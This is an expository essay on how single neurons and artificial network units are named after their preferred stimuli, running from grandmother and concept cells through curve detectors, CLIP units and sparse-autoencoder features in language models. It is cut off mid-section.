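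They concluded that *a* most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%, with an average of 0.54% under the strict definition of a response. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each cell would respond to about 50 to 150 of them. The medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons, so a typical stimulus would excite about 5 million. These estimates depend partly on how much firing counts as a response. The average rises to 1.2% under a looser definition that requires firing to exceed the background by only three standard deviations.

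Several biases affect this estimate. The experimenters preferred pictures of familiar things, which excite more cells than unfamiliar ones, and they could not count cells that stayed silent throughout a session. Waydo and colleagues cite evidence that an electrode in the rat's hippocampus may have 120 to 140 cells within range, of which experimenters usually identify one to five. If the other cells almost never fire for anything, the average cell could respond to as few as about two things out of 10,000. This wouldn't make the detected cells any more exclusive, but some of the silent ones might be much closer to grandmother cells.

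On the other hand, some of the cells that did not respond may have nothing to do with recognising things, which would make the estimate too low. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of these cells, the average rose from 0.54% to 0.9%. The cells might also signal that something is recent or familiar rather than identify it. In that case, a cell might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things a memory system is tracking at the time.

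The calculation also assumes that all cells are equally sparse, but the results suggest that they are not. In a typical session, an average sparseness of 0.54% should produce about 16 responsive signals, responding to a total of 18 pictures. The team found only eight, but these responded to 16 pictures. So fewer cells responded than the model predicts, and those that did were less selective. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* (Collins and Jin, 2006) allowed sparseness to vary between cells and concluded that the same recordings could include very selective cells that resemble grandmother cells, if other cells use a more distributed code.

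### What counts as a grandmother cell

Scientists who disagree about whether grandmother cells exist often mean different things by the term. *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) collects several definitions. Roy's own is the broadest and includes cells for categories such as animals or houses. The table compares the main senses and applies each to the Aniston cell.

| What "grandmother cell" means | Who uses this sense | Is the Aniston cell one? |
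|---|---|---|
| The only neuron that represents a particular person or thing | Mainly critics, as a caricature | Almost certainly not, since a few electrodes would never have found it |
| One of many neurons that respond to the same single thing and nothing else | Gross; Lettvin's story | No, because it also responded to Kudrow |
| A neuron that codes for one familiar thing, although similar things may also excite it | Bowers | Disputed |
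| A high-level neuron that is selective for some differences and ignores others | Barlow, in 2009 | Yes |
| A neuron that represents any complex concept, including a category | Roy | Yes |

By the last two definitions, grandmother cells clearly exist, and Barlow wrote in 2009 that scientists could now record from them reliably. But he meant cells much less exclusive than Lettvin's fictional ones. Roy's definition includes even a cell that responds to every animal.

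Roy also overstates how common concept cells are. He says Quian Quiroga and his colleagues estimated that 40% of cells in the medial temporal lobe represent a person or thing in this way. In the 2005 paper, the share was close to 40% only among the signals that responded to something (51 out of 132), and was about 5% among all the signals in the experiment.

### Bowers and his critics

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, defended the third definition in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009). He argued against a common view in psychology, associated with parallel distributed processing (PDP) models. In these networks of simple units, many units together represent each word or object, and each unit helps to represent many of them. Localist models instead have a separate unit for each word or object. Bowers argued that recordings of highly selective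 neurons fit localist models better than psychologists had thought.

His main point is that a neuron can be excited by things it doesn't code for. In one well-known localist model of reading, each word has its own unit. The letters of "blur" strongly excite the unit for "blur", but they also weakly excite the unit for "blue", because the two words share three letters. The "blue" unit still codes only for "blue". By the same reasoning, a cell could respond a little to Kudrow and still be an Aniston cell.

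Bowers also rejected some easy objections. He did not claim that only one neuron represents each thing, so losing a single cell would not erase anyone's memory of their grandmother. He also did not claim that there are separate cells for grandmother laughing and grandmother crying, or for whole sentences. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers stressed that the theory applies only to familiar things, and that nobody had proposed single neurons for unfamiliar words or faces.

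Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied to Bowers that recordings cannot show whether a cell belongs to a localist or a distributed system. In both kinds of model, several units respond to each thing, and each unit responds at least a little to several things. An Aniston cell's weak response to Kudrow could therefore be an accidental side effect in a localist system or part of how a distributed system represents her. Telling these apart requires knowing how the cell's connections contribute to recognition. In the reading model, removing the unit for "time" stops the model from recognising "time" as a word, but nobody has done the equivalent with an Aniston cell.

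They also argued that a code is local or distributed only in relation to a particular set of things. The reading model has letter units below its word units. A unit for "t" is local with respect to letters because it stands for one of them, but it is part of a distributed code for words because it responds to "time", "tide" and many others. An Aniston cell could similarly be local with respect to actresses and part of a distributed code for television series.

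A further objection is that "one thing" is hard to define. A grandmother is a clear case, but most of the things people recognise, such as a particular slice of toast, are seen only once. A single cell for toast in general would not distinguish burnt toast from buttered toast, or one kind of bread from another, and sometimes these differences matter. However many such cells the localist adds, people will be able to make some distinction that the cells cannot. If the localist instead gives each remembered slice its own cell and lets all of them help to recognise the next one, then knowledge of toast is spread over many cells, which Bowers set out to deny.

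This argument is strong against a theory that explains all recognition with single-purpose cells, but weaker against Bowers's narrower claim about familiar things, because a person may have cells for grandmother without having one for each slice of toast. However, the narrower claim leaves much everyday recognition unexplained, and a brain that needs a distributed code for unfamiliar things could use it for familiar ones too.

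Bowers and his critics also disagreed about the estimate of 50 to 150 things per cell. According to Plaut and McClelland, Bowers suggested that these might all be views of the same person. They answered that Waydo's *a* is the fraction of distinct things a cell responds to. If a cell with an *a* of 0.2% responded to only one thing, the patient could know only 500 things, which is far too few. Their arithmetic is correct, but Waydo's method treats every picture as an independent test. Sessions with several pictures of the same person would break this assumption and make a cell look less selective than it is.

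Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) argued in *Measuring sparseness in the brain* that distributed, localist and grandmother-cell codes are hard to separate in real recordings because they all lie on one scale of sparseness. They preferred to measure where a brain area falls on that scale, which may vary between areas. Scientists can estimate this number, but it doesn't by itself answer Bowers's question. Two cells that each respond to ten things have the same sparseness, even if one responds to ten people from the same family and the other to ten unrelated things.

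Bowers answered both comments in 2010 and repeated that grandmother cells are plausible if the term means what psychologists call a localist unit. He later argued with Martin and Gale, in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, that scientists had been testing the wrong thing. They wrote that the issue is how the visual system identifies familiar things. If monkeys see only strangers' faces, for example, and many cells respond to each face in a graded way, that is no evidence against special cells for faces the monkeys know well.

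This is a fair demand, and the concept-cell experiments partly meet it, because they used pictures of people the patients knew. But the experiments help Bowers less than one might expect. His theory is about how people recognise things by sight, and people can still do that after losing the region that contains the concept cells.

### Does the brain need these cells to recognise anyone?

In 1953 a surgeon removed the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could still recognise people and objects he had known before, but could not form new long-lasting memories. Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch accept that their patient probably did not need the Aniston cell to recognise the actress. They think the cell helps form new memories about her, such as the memory of having seen her picture in the hospital.

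The timing of the responses fits this explanation. The human cells began to respond about 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared, while groups of face cells in monkeys carry the most information about an individual face before 200 milliseconds. Comparing species is risky, but concept cells may well respond to the result of recognition instead of producing it. In that respect they differ from the gnostic units that Konorski proposed as the basis of perception.

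Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, take this doubt further. They accept that very selective cells exist but question whether the brain uses them to recognise anything. They compare such a cell to a light on a food-serving machine that turns green whenever the machine is about to serve salad. The light is a perfect "salad detector", but the machine would serve the same salad without it.

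Their main evidence comes from 219 cells in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that had learned to sort pictures into trees and other things. A computer program could tell from the cells' responses which kind of picture the monkey had seen, with 83% accuracy. Removing 57 cells that responded to only one category did not significantly change the program's accuracy, but removing 49 cells that responded to both categories and preferred one made it much lower. Each of the 57 exclusive cells responded to only some of the pictures in its category, and together they did not cover the whole range of trees.

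The result shows that broadly tuned cells can carry enough information to sort the pictures. But the experiment removed cells from a computer program's input, not from a monkey, so it cannot show which cells the monkey's brain relies on. The exclusive cells are also poor examples of grandmother cells, because a true "tree cell" would respond to trees in general.

Thomas and French also point out that brain damage does not seem to make people lose one familiar thing while sparing everything else. In a review they cite of 79 patients who had trouble with particular categories, such as living things, none had lost only a single person or object. Lettvin's Portnoy would be such a patient, but Akakhievitch had to pick out each mother cell individually, which a stroke cannot do. If the cells for each person are scattered evenly through a region, an injury that destroys a tenth of the region will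 destroy about a tenth of the cells for each person. We would therefore not expect to find a real Portnoy even if grandmother cells exist.

### Thoughts, films and stories

Researchers usually name concept cells after testing them with still pictures on a laptop, but they have also tested them in situations closer to everyday life. In one experiment, which Roy describes, Moran Cerf and his colleagues (2010) studied whether patients could control their cells by thinking. They found four cells in each patient, each responding to a different picture. They then superimposed two of these pictures, each at half strength, and asked the patient to concentrate on one. A computer measured the cells' firing every tenth of a second and made the picture with the more active cell more visible.

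The chosen picture fully replaced the other in 596 of 864 trials, or 69%. The reverse happened in 202 trials, and time ran out in 66. Each trial began with an equal mix of the two people's pictures, so the patient's thoughts must have influenced the cells. A computer used the cells' signals to change the display, so the experiment does not show that the brain itself relies on their firing.

Hagar Gelbard-Sagiv and colleagues (2008) recorded from patients' cells while the patients watched short film clips, then asked them to say which clips came to mind. Cells that had responded to a particular clip fired again shortly before the patient mentioned it, although nothing on the screen could have prompted them. This is good evidence that the cells take part in memory as well as perception. But a clip can combine a famous character with a place, an action and sounds, so a cell's response to the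 clip does not show which of these the cell should be named after.

Researchers can use full-length films to test whether a cell responds to a character across many scenes. Franziska Gerken and colleagues recorded from patients watching one and found that they could tell from the combined activity of many neurons when a main character was on the screen. This does not mean that any single neuron fires reliably each time the character appears, which is what a name such as "Aniston cell" suggests.

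In 2024, Doris Dijksterhuis and colleagues tested whether concept cells also respond to pronouns. They recorded from the hippocampus while patients read sentences about people they knew, followed by a sentence with a pronoun. A cell that responded to one person's name became active again when "he" or "she" referred to that person. The word "she" is the same whoever it refers to, so the cell's response must have depended on how the patient understood the sentence. The name "concept cell" therefore fits these cells better than any description of a visual stimulus.

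A change of context might still alter what a cell responds to. Plaut and McClelland note that the same cell in a rat's hippocampus can respond to completely different places in two very similar environments. If human concept cells behaved like this, an Aniston cell might fire for her in one story and for someone else in another. In 2025, Hernan Rey and colleagues tested this by teaching patients two stories about the same person or place. Nearly all the cells that responded to the person or place did so equally in both stories, and the cells' activity did not reveal which story the patient was thinking of.

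Pronouns and stories are severe tests of invariance, and the cells' responses held up well. These tests are much weaker for specificity, because the researchers followed cells that had already responded to a particular person and compared that person with only a few others. A cell that also responds to 49 things outside the experiment would give the same results.

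## Named units in image-recognition networks

Researchers can test a unit in an artificial neural network more thoroughly than a concept cell, because a hospital patient can look at only so many pictures. They can show the network more than a million images, read every unit's exact response and repeat the test whenever they like. They still name units by the stimuli that excite them most, so naming a unit involves the same three claims as naming a neuron.

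A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. This output, the unit's activation, corresponds to a neuron's firing rate. In a convolutional network, the same weights apply at every position in the image, so one "unit" is a set of copies that respond to the same pattern in different places. Most of the studies below use AlexNet or InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), two early networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from the ImageNet collection. Training assigns each output unit a category, such as "school bus", but nobody chooses what the units in the earlier, hidden layers respond to.

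### Collecting images and making them

The simplest way to name a hidden unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, find those that excite the unit most and look for what they share. In 2015 Bolei Zhou and colleagues did this with the 60 images that most excited each unit. They asked people to describe the part of each image that drove the unit, and called the unit an object detector if more than 75% of the images fitted one description. For one "lamp detector", 84% of the images did.

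This method resembles the frog experiment, in which Lettvin's team also tried a wide range of stimuli and looked for what the effective ones had in common. It has the same weakness, because the name depends on which images are in the collection. If many of them show clocks, a unit that responds to curves can look like a clock detector.

The other method, feature visualisation, makes a new image that excites the unit more than any photograph does. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the procedure:

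1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Calculate, for every pixel, how much a small change in its brightness would raise or lower the activation.
4. Change all the pixels slightly in the directions that raise it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation is high.

In symbols, each round replaces the image *x* with

*x* + *η* × ∂*a*/∂*x*,

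where *a* is the activation, *η* sets the size of the step, and ∂*a*/∂*x* is the list of effects from step 3. The frog experiment had no equivalent of this step. Lettvin's team could change a paper shape and listen for more spikes, but nobody can calculate how every point of light on a frog's retina affects a neuron. The nearest biological methods either breed images by trial and error or do the calculation on a computer model of the cell.

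Without constraints, the procedure produces fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but doesn't resemble anything in a photograph. Researchers therefore penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step so that only robust patterns remain. They can also restrict the search to images that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate. Stronger constraints make the picture more realistic, but they also make it harder to know how much of the picture comes from the unit rather than the constraints.

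Olah and colleagues argue that synthesizing images to excite a unit separates what causes its response from what merely accompanies the cause. But a single synthetic image can suggest too narrow a name. For one unit, the image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they synthesized several images that differed from each other, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs that excited the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur.

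### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) made the most thorough early case for naming units by what excites them. They studied ten units in layer 3b of InceptionV1, each of which prefers curves at a particular orientation. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months. Some researchers doubted that hidden units stand for anything a person could describe, but most of them accepted oriented filters like those of simple cells, and curves seemed only a modest step beyond these.

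"Curve Detectors" claims that the units it studies are excited by curves themselves, rather than by something that tends to accompany curves, and that they tolerate changes in radius, colour and brightness. It also claims that the units have no second, unrelated preferred stimulus and that together they cover all orientations. Most of the detailed tests concern one unit, 3b:379.

| Evidence | What the team did | What they found |
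|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | Ran feature visualisation, including a version that rewards variety | Every image showed curves |
| Photographs | Sampled images at every level of activation, not just the highest | Clear curves at the top, flawed curves lower down, mostly straight lines or no arcs near zero |
| Attribution | Multiplied each input to the unit by its weight, to see which parts of a photograph drove the response | In a clock, for example, the curve mattered |
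| Hand labels | Sorted over 800 images without seeing the activations | The labels largely matched the activations |
| Rotation | Measured responses to natural images at different orientations | A bell-shaped tuning curve for each unit, with different peaks |
| Drawn shapes | Varied the orientation and curvature of artificial curves and angles | Activations up to 24 standard deviations above average for curves, and weaker ones for angles |
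| Weights | Worked out how earlier units combine to produce the response | A method that the team could rebuild by hand |

The drawn shapes are the closest match to the frog's paper silhouettes. The evidence from the weights has no biological counterpart, because nobody could measure the strength of every connection to a convexity detector. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the team used what they had learned from the weights to build artificial curve units from scratch. These responded approximately as the originals do across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence that the team understood how the units become selective for curves, though it doesn't show what later layers do with the units' output.

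The evidence for specificity is weaker. Unit 3b:379 responds to about 11% of the image patches in the dataset, and most of those responses are weak. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted each response by its strength, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation. They explain the rest as the result of labelling errors and noisy images that make the unit misfire. Attribution revealed faint curves in some images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated, and the team suggested that in these cases the unit was a "superhuman curve detector".

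That defence risks becoming circular. Attribution pictures show what excited the unit, so they cannot independently confirm that the image contained a curve. For independent confirmation, people who had seen neither the activations nor the attribution pictures would have to find the same curves.

The study also leaves unclear how many curves the unit misses. Most of the patches labelled as curves appeared to produce a weak response or none. Labelling errors could explain much of this, because the unit doesn't respond to 89% of patches. If the labeller wrongly marked one in 100 of those as a curve, these errors alone would add about nine apparent misses per 1,000 patches, perhaps more than the number of clear curves. The team left out the usual graph of hits against false alarms for this reason.

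Two other findings complicate the name. The units also respond to short lines that stick out from a curve like the teeth of a comb, and nobody knows why. Changes to a drawn curve that a person can barely see can also shift the activation by several standard deviations. In the next layer, the team found a unit that seemed to prefer upward-facing curves but had confusing responses at other angles. Photographs suggested that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant. The team accepted that choosing between "curve" and "cup" at this stage is a matter of judgement.

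### CLIP's "Spider-Man" unit

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, learned to match images from the internet with their captions. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found units in its image network that resemble human concept cells. They compared one, the "Spider-Man" unit (number 244), with the "Halle Berry" cell. The unit responds to photographs of the character in costume, comic-book drawings and an image of the word "spider"; the Halle Berry cell also responds to photographs, drawings and writing. By contrast, a face unit in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawn faces or text.

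The Berry and Spider-Man labels hold up equally well as claims of invariance, but the Berry label holds up better as a claim of specificity. The Berry cell did not respond to other pictures of Catwoman, a character Berry had played. The Spider-Man unit also responds to real spiders, spider-themed icons, and other heroes and villains from the films and comics. A spider and a man in a red mask look nothing alike, so the link between them is probably a word. The comparison is biased in favour of the human cell because the patient saw far fewer pictures than the network did.

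Other units have similar associations. A Barack Obama unit also responds to Michelle Obama, and a "morning" unit to pictures of breakfast, though more weakly in both cases. CLIP has no Jennifer Aniston unit, but a unit for the series *Friends* responds to her. Some associations seem to depend on spelling. For example, one unit responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, also reports a "Middle East" unit associated with terrorism. A purely geographical name would hide that association.

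The team examined the Donald Trump unit most closely. They labelled about 650 images by hand and found that over 90% of those that raised its activation by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Pictures of Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked with him, excited the unit less. Pictures of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags pushed its activation below zero, which the unit's name doesn't convey. The 90% figure doesn't measure how often pictures of Trump fail to produce such a strong response.

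The same method revealed a larger problem with a unit for part of Africa. Its strongest responses were to flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium responses, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on people's ethnicity. Naming the unit by its top images would therefore miss what it usually does.

In a sample of 50 units from the same layer, Goh and colleagues considered 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and 6% made no sense to them. These were the team's own judgements and were not tested as predictions on new images. The team avoided the term "concept neurons" because it might encourage people to read too much into the units. They compared a unit named after a person to a landscape of associations in which that person is the tallest peak.

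CLIP's units probably also serve a different purpose from concept cells, which may help people form memories. CLIP's units help match pictures with captions. Goh's team quoted Quian Quiroga on the transformation from visual shapes to concepts but left out his remarks about memory, which they considered less relevant. The units carry information that even a simple classifier can use. In one test, a classifier that used an average of only three units per category included the right ImageNet category among its five best guesses 56.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance.

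The team also found that writing in a picture can override the rest of it. CLIP gave a 95.5% probability that a photograph of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it showed an iPod. The "finance" unit responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. OpenAI describes this as forcing the finance unit to fire. But the dollar signs could affect many other units, so the experiment doesn't isolate the finance unit's role.

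Later work suggests that such units do not depend on learning from images and text together. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) studied GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, and used a linear layer to convert the output of an image network into a form that GPT-J could process. It found units inside GPT-J that respond to images and text with similar meanings.

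### Do "object detectors" detect objects?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied the standard tests for a detector to units that already had names or high selectivity scores. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks.) They ran all of ImageNet through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 photographs it classified correctly, and measured how 5,210 units in the network's last three hidden layers responded to them.

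One common measure of selectivity adapts the index used for face cells, comparing a unit's responses to its preferred category with its responses to all other categories. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested scored above 0.9. Zhou's measure, the share of the 60 images that most excite a unit that belong to one category, was above 0.9 for only 14 of them.

A unit in an earlier layer, fc6.1199, shows why both measures can mislead. Of the 60 images that activated it most strongly, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, so it would count as a Monarch detector under Zhou's rule. But 1,241 of the photographs showed Monarchs, and a threshold high enough to admit only those 60 images would miss 95% of the Monarch photographs. The unit did not respond at all to 72 of them.

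Lowering the threshold includes more Monarch butterflies but also far more other images. Gale's team chose the threshold that maximises the hit rate minus the share of other images that pass, which gave a score of 0.82. They report that over 99% of the images above this threshold were not Monarchs. Their other figures imply at most 98.7%, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

The rarity of Monarchs explains much of this, as rarity did for the invented bug detector. Only about one photograph in 580 shows a Monarch. A response above the lower threshold still multiplies the odds of a Monarch by at least seven, so later layers could use it. The average activation was 39 for Monarchs and, by my calculation from the selectivity score, about 1.6 for other images. Because other images are so much more common, Monarchs still account for only about 4% of the unit's total activation.

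No other unit did much better. The team looked for the one with the largest share of a category's images above every image from any other category. The best, another Monarch unit, managed 8%. They also examined a few units in newer networks that an automated method, Network Dissection, had labelled as object detectors. This method measures how well the area where a unit is active overlaps with the area that the named object covers:

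overlap = pixels in both areas / pixels in either area.

Network Dissection accepts a label for a unit when the image regions that activate the unit overlap with the regions carrying that label by more than a lenient threshold of 0.04. In each of three networks, the unit with the highest score for buses responded more to buses than to other things on average, but none reached Zhou's threshold of 75% precision.

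These results are strong evidence against calling such units object detectors, but they don't rule out narrower names. Gale and colleagues suggest that fc6.1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other categories. If that feature is, say, a pattern of orange and black, many of the false alarms may be correct responses to the pattern. To test this, someone would have to label the pattern in photographs, much as Cammarata labelled curves.

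Evidence is mixed on whether the network uses these units. Gale's team cite one study in which removing the most selective units tended to harm recognition of the matching category more than recognition of other categories. In another, highly selective units were not especially important to the network's performance.

Jeffrey Bowers, who defends grandmother cells in the brain, worked on Gale's study. In earlier work with small networks that learned to recall several words at once, he had found units that responded perfectly to one letter or word. These units did not appear when the networks learned words one at a time. He proposes that overlapping patterns for several words would blend together in memory, and that a separate unit for each word avoids this. AlexNet processes one image at a time, so it may not need such units, although the networks' difference in size could also explain the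 result.

### Predicting a response from pictures

A unit's name can help people predict how the unit will respond even if the name fails as a description of an object. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how well people could predict the responses of units from many layers of InceptionV1 after seeing example images. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The example images were either synthetic or ordinary photographs.

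Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was larger, with 72% correct for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. With a single reference image, accuracy was about 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than other participants, and units that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

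The team had included the photographs only as a baseline. They defended testing with photographs, which might give an unfair advantage to people who had practised on photographs, on the grounds that an explanation is usually meant to predict how the network handles natural input, which is also the purpose of a unit's name.

But the test was deliberately easy. One of the two new photographs came from the top of the unit's activation range and the other from the bottom, so participants never had to judge borderline images. Someone who thought fc6.1199 detects Monarchs could do well on such pairs without realising how many other things activate it.

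Gale's team instead showed people panels of 100 synthetic images, each panel produced by a generator network for one AlexNet unit, and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of people said yes for fewer than 5% of the units tested in two hidden layers. Even for those units, the object people named often differed from the category of the photograph that most excited the unit. The question excluded colours and textures, so a unit that responds to fur would count as uninterpretable. Borowski's participants could use such patterns without naming them, which may be why they did so much better.

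### When a synthetic image misleads

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations show almost anything, while it handles photographs nearly as before. In one case they changed the visualisations of a whole layer, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could therefore choose the pictures that a regulator relied on to inspect its network. The researchers thought this scenario might rarely be plausible and used it mainly to show that a unit's visualisation may not reflect its normal behaviour.

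They then tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They used its output units, whose correct names are known, and compared how photographs and synthetic images activated all the earlier layers. If a synthetic "cat" shows what the network responds to in real cats, both should activate similar units along the way. For each layer, the score was

(*V* − *D*) / (*S* − *D*),

where *V* is the similarity between the activity for photographs of a category and for its synthetic image. *S* is the similarity between photographs of the same category, and *D* between photographs of different categories. A score of 1 means that the synthetic image is as good a match as another photograph of a cat, and 0 that it is no better than a photograph of a pizza.

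The score stayed close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Synthetic images therefore excite the "cat" unit largely by a different route than images of real cats do. This is a good reason not to name a unit from its synthetic image alone. It doesn't directly undermine the curve detectors, which are only a few layers from the input image and which much other evidence supports.

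Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what even perfect visualisations of this kind can reveal about a unit. Suppose that a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and that someone knows exactly which images produce the two extremes. If they guess 0.5 for every other image, they will never be wrong by more than 0.5. If all they know besides those two images is that the unit belongs to a neural network, no method can guarantee a smaller error, because another unit could have the same two extreme images and respond very differently to the rest.

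This is the most general statement of the difference between a unit's preferred stimulus and its specificity. But it covers only what can be guaranteed, and real units may be more predictable than the worst case, as the 82% accuracy in Borowski's experiment suggests. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to form hypotheses about a unit rather than to confirm them, and always viewing these images alongside photographs from the dataset.

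### Patterns without a unit of their own

Some of these difficulties arise because a single unit may be the wrong thing to name. Olah and colleagues had already found a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and foxes and to the bodies of cars. Goh's team concluded that the unit responds to either one, rather than to the roughly similar shape of eyes and headlights, because feature visualisation produced a complete cat's head with whiskers as well as the metal corners of a car.

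A network can also recognise something without having a unit for it. OpenAI's researchers found that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, but they could not find a San Francisco unit. Most of the people CLIP recognises also have no unit of their own. Combinations of units represent them. The Trump unit, for example, helps represent Pence.

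Cammarata and colleagues found two large gaps in the orientations that their ten curve detectors cover. Other units, which respond to curves at two different angles, partly fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) re-examined the same network with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a small number of active features. It found more curve detectors that fill the gaps, and separated some units with mixed responses into simpler features. The original claim that the network detects curves at all orientations therefore looks better supported than it did in 2020, but some of the detectors are patterns of activity across several units, which a search through single units would miss.

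## Named features in language models

Sparse autoencoders, which found the missing curve detectors, have also found millions of features in language models for researchers to name. Each feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers treat as standing for one thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a mistake in computer code. They usually name a feature after the text that activates it most. People wrote most of this text for other people to read, so artificial stimuli are less of a worry than in experiments on frogs and cats. The greater risk is that researchers look only at the strongest responses, and only in one collection of text.

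### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern across this list, and the model's activity can contain a lot of the pattern or very little. Researchers look for directions because they suspect that a model represents many more things than it has units. This would be possible if each thing had its own direction and the directions overlapped slightly, which they call superposition. A single unit would then contribute to many directions and respond to many unrelated things.

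Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on activity from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that the AI company Anthropic was then offering to the public. The autoencoder first calculates how active each feature is:

*f<sub>i</sub>* = max(0, *e<sub>i</sub>* · *x* + *c<sub>i</sub>*).

Here *x* is the model's activity for one token, *e<sub>i</sub>* is a list of weights for feature *i*, and *c<sub>i</sub>* is a constant. The activation *f<sub>i</sub>* is never negative. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the model's activity by adding the features' directions together in proportion to their activations:

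*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f<sub>i</sub>* *w<sub>i</sub>*,

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of feature *i* and *b* is a constant list of numbers. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to minimise the loss,

average of [ ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f<sub>i</sub>* ‖*w<sub>i</sub>*‖ ].

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activity, so it favors an accurate copy. The second is a penalty on the total activation, weighted by *λ*, which favors a copy that uses few features. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖*w<sub>i</sub>*‖, because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the activations smaller and the directions longer.

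The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity. About 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million that were active at least once.

Researchers label a feature much as they label a unit in an image network. They find the passages that activate it most and look for what those passages have in common. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so researchers often have another language model read the passages and write the label.

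### One unit, a different meaning in each dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much a unit's label can depend on the text used to choose it. They studied single units in the last layer of BERT, an earlier language model. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and named the unit confidently.

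To find out how common this was, the team took 624,712 sentences from four collections. They showed annotators groups of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences shared a pattern. Some groups contained the sentences that most activated one of 25 units. Others contained the top sentences for a random direction or ten sentences chosen at random. The annotators did not know whether a group contained top sentences or random ones.

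| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a unit | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

Units had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The result for random directions is an even bigger problem for naming units, because there is no reason to think that a random direction stands for anything. A clear pattern among the top ten sentences is therefore very weak evidence that a unit has a meaning.

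Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the collections. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activity, so the sentences furthest along any direction differ from one collection to the next. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close to each other and share a topic. The annotators also contributed, since some were much quicker than others to see a pattern.

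The team left open the possibility that BERT has meaningful directions. For 1.9% of pairs of a unit and a common token, the token became steadily more or less frequent as the unit's activation rose in all four collections, far more than chance would produce. But such trends are hard to see in the top ten sentences, where people usually look.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets as a precaution. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) draws its text from the Pile, a large dataset made up of smaller ones, and finds that each unit's top examples come from at least two of these. This guards against patterns specific to a single source, but the examples are still only those that excite the unit most strongly.

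### Labels that another model writes

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated the naming of units. GPT-4 wrote a label for each of 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL, then used the label alone to predict how active the unit would be on each token of new text. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a score of 1 meant a perfect match.

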